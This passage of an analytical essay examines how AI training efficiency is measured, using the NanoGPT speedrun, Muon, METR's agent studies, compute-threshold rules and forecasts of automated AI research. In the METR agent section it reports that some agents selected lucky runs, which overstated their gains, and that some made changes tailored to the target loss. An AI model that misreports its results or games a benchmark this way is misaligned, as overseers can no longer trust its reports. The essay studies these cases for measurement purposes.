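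As a check on his estimate, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold reduction over seven years. He suggests the reduction could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from core methods, 2.5-fold from hardware-specific optimisation and 8-fold from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his estimate is possible.

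One critic in the comments listed more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of the paper's authors replied that these fell outside its period, which ends in 2023. Byrnes first estimated 3-fold to 5-fold, then raised the estimate to 10-fold after such comments. The critic put the Muon optimiser alone at about 2-fold, which looks too high, since Wen and colleagues found at most a 1.4-fold gain over a well-tuned AdamW.

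The critic also noted that Gopher, a 2021 model, used about a tenth as much compute as two 2023 model families to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. He took this as evidence of large gains from unpublished methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developer had trained it on about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the difference. The comparison cannot separate the effect of methods from the effect of data.

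Mixture-of-experts is a more serious problem for the estimate. One of the studies that Forethought cites suggests that it gives a 7-fold gain at large budgets. If so, Byrnes's other allowances would bring the total to about 20-fold. Another commenter objected to leaving out reinforcement learning, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one on many tasks. Byrnes agrees that it matters but does not count it as training efficiency in this narrow sense. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much compute developers now need to reach a given score on reasoning tasks.

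## Contests that reward fast training

In a training contest, the organisers set a level of performance and rank entrants by how quickly or cheaply they reach it. Entrants design the whole run for that target, which removes the main bias in the AlexNet count. But a winning time can come from better chips, better software or better training methods, depending on what the rules let entrants change.

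| Contest | Fixed by the rules | Left to entrants | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench | Task and target accuracy | Model, training method, software and hardware | Time or cost |
| MLPerf Training (closed division) | Data, target quality and model | Hardware and software | Time |
| AlgoPerf | Data, targets, models and hardware | Training algorithm, such as the optimiser | Time across several tasks |
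| NanoGPT speedrun | Data, target loss and hardware | Model design, training method and software | Time |

In the DAWNBench contest, the cost of training an image classifier to about ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. That drop also includes any savings from cheaper chips. MLPerf mostly compares hardware, because everyone trains the same model and an entrant can win by using more chips. AlgoPerf comes closest to isolating the training algorithm, but its rules exclude gains from new model designs.

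### The NanoGPT speedrun

The *Modded-NanoGPT* speedrun (Jordan, 2024) has the most detailed public record of any of these contests. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants may not change the training text or how it is split into tokens. Jordan lists one 2.77-minute run separately because it broke this rule by using a better tokeniser.

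| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's reproduction |
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding of word order |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Several newer design choices, including a different activation function |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | Faster attention code and much longer inputs |
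| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 | Several small changes to attention and the optimiser |
| 78 | March 2026 | 1.43 (85.56 seconds) | Result of many small gains since record 20 |

METR later counted 82 records up to April 2026 and put the total speed-up at 33-fold, which implies a time of about 82 seconds.

Training time halved about every two months until January 2025, then only once over the next 14 months. Early entrants were mostly catching up with published research, which explains much of the slowdown. METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to sort the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later ones were inventions.

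A long-run rate therefore has to be measured from before the contest began. METR cites separate analyses by Whitfill and by Hans Gundlach, who also worked on the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers. Both find that the number of operations needed to train a model to GPT-2's level has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, that is a 27-fold to 41-fold reduction, about as much as entrants gained in two years of the speedrun. The two results are consistent if the 2024 baseline was still close to the 2019 design, so that entrants could add five years of other people's discoveries in a few months.

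This rate of 1.6-fold a year excludes gains from better training data, because the rules fix the data. Byrnes guesses that better data gave an 8-fold gain over the same seven years. Including that gain raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year, which is closer to the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found for published language models. Because the speedrun uses small models, its rate would also leave out most of any gain that grows with scale.

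### Fewer operations or faster processing

On fixed hardware, training time can fall because the run uses fewer operations or because the chips perform more of them each second. In the speedrun's first eight months, nearly all of the gain came from fewer operations. Karpathy's baseline trained on 10 billion tokens and the early 2025 record on 0.73 billion, 13.7 times fewer, while the time fell 15-fold. If the operations per token stayed about the same, faster processing contributed a factor of only 1.1.

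Engineering mattered more than this factor suggests, because some of it offset slowdowns that new methods had introduced. For example, Muon's extra calculations slowed each training step until Jordan divided them among the eight chips, which cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes.

Later records show a similar pattern. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough time savings for 16 changes. Ten changes to the model or training method saved 19 seconds. Six engineering changes saved 9 seconds, about 5% of a run that had taken nearly three minutes.

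Faster processing seems to have mattered far more before the contest. Whitfill estimates that training to GPT-2's level has become 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019. Fewer operations would account for a factor of 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for everything else, such as lower-precision arithmetic and Flash Attention. Very little of that remainder can have come from the speedrun. A later METR study describes the 700-fold figure as a fall in the compute needed, which would be true only if faster processing had contributed nothing.

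Estimates based on cost give other totals. METR quotes Gundlach's figure of about 75-fold. Jordan reports that Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 cost $576. That is 1/75 of the estimated cost of OpenAI's original run, and Karpathy's $73 nanochat run cut the cost another eightfold in less than two years. These totals include the effect of cheaper chips.

The nanochat project's leaderboard ranks runs by training time. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, a model must beat GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, a collection of language tasks. An example run scored 0.25851 after 3.04 hours and 4.3 × 10^19 operations. Because the target is a task score rather than a loss on one dataset, entrants can gain by choosing training text that suits the tasks.

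Designing a run to hit a target can mean training a model less than any developer who wanted the best possible model would. With nanochat's default ratio of 10.5 tokens per parameter, a 24-layer model falls just short of GPT-2 and a 26-layer model overshoots it. The documentation suggests either training the smaller model for longer or cutting the larger one's ratio to 8.25 so that it matches GPT-2 exactly.

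### How the contest distorts its own measure

Saving a few seconds matters more as runs get shorter. Until early 2025, entrants could use a compiler setting that searched for faster code for about 25 minutes before the clock started and cut about 3 seconds from the timed run. Three seconds is 0.1% of the original 45-minute run but 3.5% of an 86-second one. Jordan banned the setting after record 21 and tightened the rule on untimed warm-up steps. Together, these changes raised the time for record 21 from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, even though the training method didn't change.

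The official times are also calculated rather than measured directly. The same code runs at slightly different speeds on different machines, so entrants run the previous record's code and their own on the same machine, then subtract the difference from the previous official time. In one case that METR describes, the previous record was 86.10 seconds, but its code took 86.74 seconds on the entrant's machine. The new code took 86.22 seconds on that machine, so the official record became 85.58. The entrant's improvement of 0.52 seconds was smaller than the 0.64-second gap between the two measurements of the old record. Small errors in these differences can build up over dozens of records.

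A second problem is that training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different losses. Jordan therefore requires enough repeated runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. This makes any single entry unlikely to pass by luck, but someone who tests many variants may still find one that does. If they tried 650 variants whose true average loss was exactly 3.28, six or seven would be expected to pass by chance.

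Entrants can also find changes that work only for a small model. Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the model's raw output scores. He tested the October 2024 version at 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. At 124 million parameters, the records from that date were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. The comparison is rough because the small models had a loss target and the large ones a benchmark target, but it suggests that much of the gain, though not all, carried over to the larger size.

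The contest's practical value depends on whether its gains carry over to other training runs. At $3 per chip-hour, a record run costs about 57 cents, so a 1% improvement saves only about half a cent each time someone repeats it.

### Muon

Muon is the clearest case of a speedrun method that spread. In most layers of a language model, the parameters form a matrix, and so does each update to them. An update matrix can be split into directions, each with a size called its singular value. With ordinary methods, a few large directions can dominate the update, whereas Muon makes all the directions roughly equal in size.

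Calculating the breakdown exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no singular value s is larger than 1, then applies this rule five times:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A program can do this to every singular value at once, without computing the values themselves, by multiplying matrices, which AI chips do very fast. A direction of size 1 and a direction of size 0.01 both end up at about 0.70. Jordan and his collaborators chose the coefficients to enlarge small values as fast as possible rather than to bring every value to exactly 1, after finding that leaving values anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.1 hardly affected training.

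Jordan reports that Adam needs about 1.5 times as much data as Muon in the speedrun, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. In a more careful comparison, Wen and colleagues found smaller gains over a well-tuned AdamW, and the gains shrank for larger models. Developers of much larger models have still adopted Muon, including those of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two open models from Chinese companies that METR cites. Their choice is good evidence that Muon works at scale, though it does not show how much compute they saved.

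Jordan and his collaborators had worked out many of Muon's details in an earlier speedrun on small images. Researchers can test ideas in such contests cheaply and within minutes, and Jordan offers to publicise anyone who sets a record. OpenAI's short-lived list of efficient models also offered recognition, but a new entry could require a full training run on ImageNet or a translation task.

### What a 1% gain costs in human effort

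In July 2026, METR estimated how much work people had put into the speedrun. Two leading contributors reported spending a total of 142 hours on six records, for a combined gain of 9.8%. METR then had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates for those six records totaled about 37% less than the reported hours, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58.

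The whole contest has taken an estimated 1,650 hours of work, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Since record 19, each 1% reduction in training time has taken about 16 hours, or $2,500. Before that, each cost about $200, because entrants were mostly applying work that others had already done. At the rate since record 19, halving the training time takes 69 such reductions, or about 1,100 hours.

The cost of a 1% gain stayed fairly steady while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although one would expect gains to become harder as the easy ideas run out. The contributors said their tools and intuition had improved while good ideas had become scarcer, and that these effects had roughly cancelled out. METR doubts that the cost would stay the same over a wider range.

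The true number of hours is probably higher. Most of the contributors' time went on ideas that failed, and people who never set a record do not appear in the data. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over the year, which METR left out of the hours for individual records. That is nearly a third of METR's total for everyone. Including it would raise the later figure from 16 hours to about 22, which still leaves out similar time from anyone else and the work behind the papers that contributors drew on.

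### What AI agents have added

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) could reproduce each record when given the code for the previous one. The agents struggled, even with detailed hints. By April 2026, four official records credited an agent alongside a person. One of these agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but not clearly different from recent human ones. It is unknown how much the people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

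In a July study, METR measured agents working alone. It gave six models up to $10,000 each and 32 H100 chips, starting from record 78. For each model, METR calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

Much of the apparent progress disappeared when METR reran the agents' solutions at least 40 times each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had selected lucky runs and made no real improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR equates gains of this size to one or two human contributions.

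The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He praised GPT-5.5's faster data-loading code but rejected changes tailored too closely to the target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
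|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If each 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, a person could match Opus 4.8's entire 1.5% gain for about $1,500, so the agent is worth using only for its first cheap finds. If each 1% costs $10,000, the same gain looks valuable. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons much, because the agents stopped finding improvements before they ran out of money.

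Agents have made larger gains on another track of the speedrun. Entrants on this track may change little besides the optimiser and its settings, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The best run reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. The agents tuned and combined known methods well, but they built on improvements that people had recently published. When the company required them to use only new ideas, they could not beat the baseline. The track has no time limit, so an optimiser can win by using more compute per step, and fewer steps need not mean less compute overall.

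Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a later experiment that removed internet access. It covered 153 runs by 18 models, starting from 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, though none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. GPT-5.5, which had reached 2,950 in the earlier experiment, reached only 3,234. It had less time and fewer runs, but the weaker result is consistent with the view that it had relied on other people's ideas. The stronger models also handled noise better. They reran experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed.

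In Anthropic's own test, Claude models try to speed up the code that trains a small language model, and the speed-up has risen from about 3-fold to about 52-fold across successive models. These much larger figures cannot be compared with METR's 1.5%, mainly because the starting code differs. METR's agents began with code that people had already made about 31 times faster, while Anthropic's task starts from code that has not been through a public contest. Prime Intellect adds that Anthropic's task runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Making slow code run well on ordinary processors can save a lot of time without removing any of the operations that training needs.

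METR saw how much an easier starting point can help when it tried the speedrun from record 12, a five-minute run. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then added changes from records 14 and 19. METR discarded those runs because the agents were probably recalling later records rather than discovering how to train faster.

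## What each measure implies for forecasts

In analyses of training to GPT-2's level, training efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is 10-fold a year. Much of the difference comes from what each measure holds constant, so a forecaster has to pick the measure that fits the question.

| Measure | What it holds fixed | Latest rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
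| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Nothing | 14 points a year since September 2024 | What will the best models be able to do? |
| METR's time horizon | A 50% success rate | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 | How long a task will models complete? |
| AlexNet count | Accuracy on ImageNet | Doubling every 16 months, to 2019 | How much less compute does an old image result take? |
| Operations to reach GPT-2's level | Performance, and in the speedrun the training text | 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year | How fast do methods for training small models improve? |
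| Ho and colleagues' regression | Loss on standard texts | 3-fold a year, to 2023 | How fast does pre-training become more efficient? |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Capability | 10-fold a year | How fast does all training become more efficient, including data and post-training? |
| Scher's catch-up estimate | Benchmark score | 20-fold a year | How soon can others match an existing model? |
| Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | Loss, at a chosen compute budget | 2.1-fold a year at 2023 budgets | How much do new designs save at that scale? |
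| Price of benchmark performance | Benchmark score | 5-fold to 12-fold a year | How fast does using a model get cheaper? |

### Effective compute at the largest developers

Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used in the largest training runs by 25, because ShuffleNet v2 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy.

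Hernandez and Brown explain this number with a thought experiment in which developers scale up the methods of 2012 to match the largest models of 2018. The developers may use more compute, more parameters, enough extra data to stop the model memorising its training examples, and some tuning, but no other improvements. They would need an estimated 7.5 million times the compute of the largest runs of 2012. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but nobody can observe that. The nearest substitute would be to hire physicists and mathematicians who had never seen modern methods, which would be very expensive.

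They call the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. They think 25 is probably too low, mainly because it leaves out the gains made when a capability first appeared, which might be 100-fold or more.

Multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold efficiency saving works only if the saving also applies to the largest runs of 2018, where nobody measured it. ShuffleNet v2 matched AlexNet's accuracy with about 10^16 operations, while a run with 300,000 times AlexNet's compute takes about 8 × 10^22, a difference of nearly seven tenfold increases. If the saving grew 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 400-fold for the largest runs, and effective compute would have grown 120 million-fold. If it shrank at the same pace, it would be only 1.5-fold, and effective compute would have grown 460,000-fold. The measurement at AlexNet's level is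 consistent with both cases. The largest runs of 2018 also included programs for Go and language, so the estimate assumes that a saving measured in image classification applies to other tasks.

Forecasts of effective compute have the same weakness, and small differences in the yearly rate compound. Over five years, efficiency improves about 10-fold at 1.6-fold a year, 243-fold at 3-fold a year and 100,000-fold at 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the yearly rate runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, which compounds over five years to a range of 32-fold to more than 300 million-fold.

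The efficiency rate matters most to forecasters who expect growth in training compute to slow. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, effective compute becomes 1,000 times larger after 3.3 years at the lowest of the three rates (1.6-fold a year) and after 1.8 years at the highest (10-fold). If training compute stops growing, the same increase takes 15 years at 1.6-fold a year, 6 years at 3-fold and 3 years at 10-fold.

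Past rates are also least reliable during a slowdown, because some of the measured gain came from running known methods at larger scale, and that part would stop when budgets stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this part at 63% a year for a Transformer compared with an LSTM. If the threefold rate includes a contribution of that size, it would fall to about 1.8-fold a year with constant budgets, and a 1,000-fold increase would take 11 years instead of 6. This correction is rough because the 63% applies only to comparisons with an LSTM.

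### How soon others can catch up

Suppose a developer can afford a tenth of the compute used to train today's best model. On a constant budget, it can match that model in about five years if training efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, two years at 3-fold, one year at 10-fold and nine months at Scher's 20-fold rate. Only a fixed-performance measure can be used for this forecast, because the target is an existing model. The trend in the best scores shows how much the leading models will have improved by then.

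Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. A gap of that size is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A new method narrows the gap between small and large developers only if it helps the small ones more, and gains that grow with scale widen it. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed 4-fold at the small developer's budget and 8-fold at a budget ten times larger. Once both developers adopt it, the leader's tenfold advantage in compute becomes a twentyfold advantage in effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.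 Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold.

Large developers can also afford to test whether an idea works at scale. Small developers can copy what large developers discover, but large developers can copy small ones too, especially when the small ones publish their models.

Distillation favours the followers. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, scored 92.8% on the MATH competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, it scored only 49.1%, against 71.5%. An analyst who looked only at MATH would conclude that the small model had almost caught up. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation works only while the leaders let others use their best models. If they stopped, catching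 up would become slower even if training methods kept improving at the same rate.

So far, the best open models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant interval on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. A constant lag means followers are improving about as fast as leaders. It doesn't measure how fast efficiency is growing, because the followers' budgets have changed and some followers have used distillation.

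These rates matter for rules that identify powerful models by their training compute. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a model just above that limit has a capability that worries regulators. Five years later, developers could reach the same capability with about 10^24 operations if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, 4 × 10^22 if it improves 3-fold, or 10^20 if it improves 10-fold. To keep covering that capability, regulators would have to lower the limit at the same rate, and the rule would then apply to many more developers.

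A forecast of when a small developer could match an old model should use the rate at which training efficiency improves for the capability in question, by any available method, including distillation. It should exclude gains that appear only because leaders train larger models, since those don't help the small developer.

A fixed limit on training compute can still identify the developers most likely to reach new capabilities first, particularly if the best methods need large budgets. But training compute is a poor way to rank individual models. GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than the weaker GPT-4.5. A distilled model can stay under a limit that its teacher exceeds, unless the rule also counts the teacher's compute. An overtrained model may exceed the limit even though a larger model, trained with less compute, would be just as capable and stay under it.

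### When automated research would speed itself up

If AI models take over the research that makes training more efficient, each improvement yields better AI researchers, who can then make further improvements. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to software research, r, defined by

efficiency = (total research effort so far)^r

Doubling the total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research it does per day. If r is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months, so the doublings get faster only if r is above 1.

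Researchers estimate r from history:

r = log(yearly growth factor of efficiency) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, which gives r = 1. They base the figure for research effort on staff numbers at leading developers, which have grown twofold to threefold a year, and on the supply of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. With the same growth in effort, an efficiency gain of 10-fold a year gives r = 2.1, and a gain of 1.6-fold gives r = 0.43. The choice of efficiency measure can therefore determine whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold.

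Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off this kind of acceleration, often called a software intelligence explosion. According to Epoch AI, they pointed out that earlier estimates of r relied on a threefold rate that was probably too low. Epoch AI expects a 10-fold rate to raise those estimates "several-fold", though the formula above gives an increase of only slightly more than twofold. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

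The estimate of r is too high if part of the efficiency gain came from larger training runs, because the formula attributes the whole gain to research. Removing the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale lowers r from 1 to about 0.56 if efficiency triples each year, and from 2.1 to about 1.7 if it grows tenfold. Anson Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely, though he does not rule it out. He notes that progress from better data, such as improved tasks for reinforcement learning, might not need larger runs.

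Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, while using ten times the compute raises capability to 1,000. Doing both raises it to 10,000. In such a world, automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute could make great discoveries that no one had enough compute to use.

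They also give a reason why history may exaggerate this problem. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because growing budgets made such methods worth finding. AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed compute would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as some academic groups do today. Past dependence on scale would then partly reflect what developers were looking for rather than a limit on what is possible.

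*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines a different constraint, the compute needed for experiments. If research needs both thinking and experiments, and one cannot easily replace the other, a vast number of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's evidence on how well one can replace the other is inconclusive.

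### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without any growth in human research staff or compute. Their condition is

r × s × k > 1

where s is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Here k is the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one. They estimate k at about 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and training compute, which means that ten times the efficiency adds about 15 points. With r = 1, s has to be at least 0.15. A model one point better would then raise research effort by 15%, the extra effort would raise efficiency by about 15%, and that would add roughly one more point.

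Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this standard switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that gain works out to about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

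They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Human labour is also only one input to research, so a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in total research effort. But the 16-point average hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising.

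Replacing the threefold efficiency rate with Epoch AI's 10-fold guess gives a return of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which seems to reverse the result, but the 10-fold rate is inconsistent with the other inputs. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year and training compute fivefold, a k of 6.5 would imply that the best score rises by 25 index points a year, but it has risen by 14. Lowering k to about 3.6 would match the observed rise and put the threshold at 13%. Adjusting k in the same way for the threefold rate gives a threshold of 19%.

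These thresholds still assume that the compute behind the best models grew fivefold a year. If it had not grown at all, the threshold would be about 8% for either efficiency rate, just below the 9% estimate. The conclusion therefore depends on compute figures that leading developers no longer publish. It also assumes that research effort grew threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort is now growing faster. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the true return is lower and the threshold is higher.

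Even a loop that passed the test might produce only a short burst of faster progress. If training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Progress on a training benchmark could accelerate without broader abilities improving any faster.

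### Anthropic's test for acceleration

Anthropic watches for signs that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. It scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, fits a line through the scores of the leading ones and compares the slope for recent models with the earlier slope. It then has to decide whether AI caused any increase. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross this threshold and is not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

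METR's review of Anthropic's internal data found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Opus 5's score of 162.1 on Anthropic's index puts it on the newer, steeper trend line that began with Claude Mythos. The forecast therefore depends heavily on what caused the speedup. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos, quotes Anthropic's view that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved. Interviews can settle whether an AI model proposed a particular breakthrough, but they are less reliable for measuring many small time savings across a company.

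A capability trend can also miss a large change in efficiency. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, about 0.30 from better methods and the rest from more compute. If AI doubled the contribution of better methods, total progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. For methods alone to double the total, efficiency would have to improve about 150-fold a year instead of sixfold. The test is still sound because Anthropic set its threshold for overall progress, but a developer could much more than double its efficiency growth before reaching that threshold.

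AI could likewise be doing much of the research without changing the slope. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance might only keep progress from slowing. The trend also misses efficiency gains that a developer uses to make models cheaper. Opus 5 scored about one point higher than Claude Fable 5, at half the price. The index counts only the one-point gain, regardless of how much of the lower price came from better training.

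Checking directly whether training efficiency is accelerating would require data on the compute used for each model and a record of which improvements came from AI. Anthropic shared some results of its internal monitoring for signs of faster research with METR, in a document it did not make public. It did so for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.
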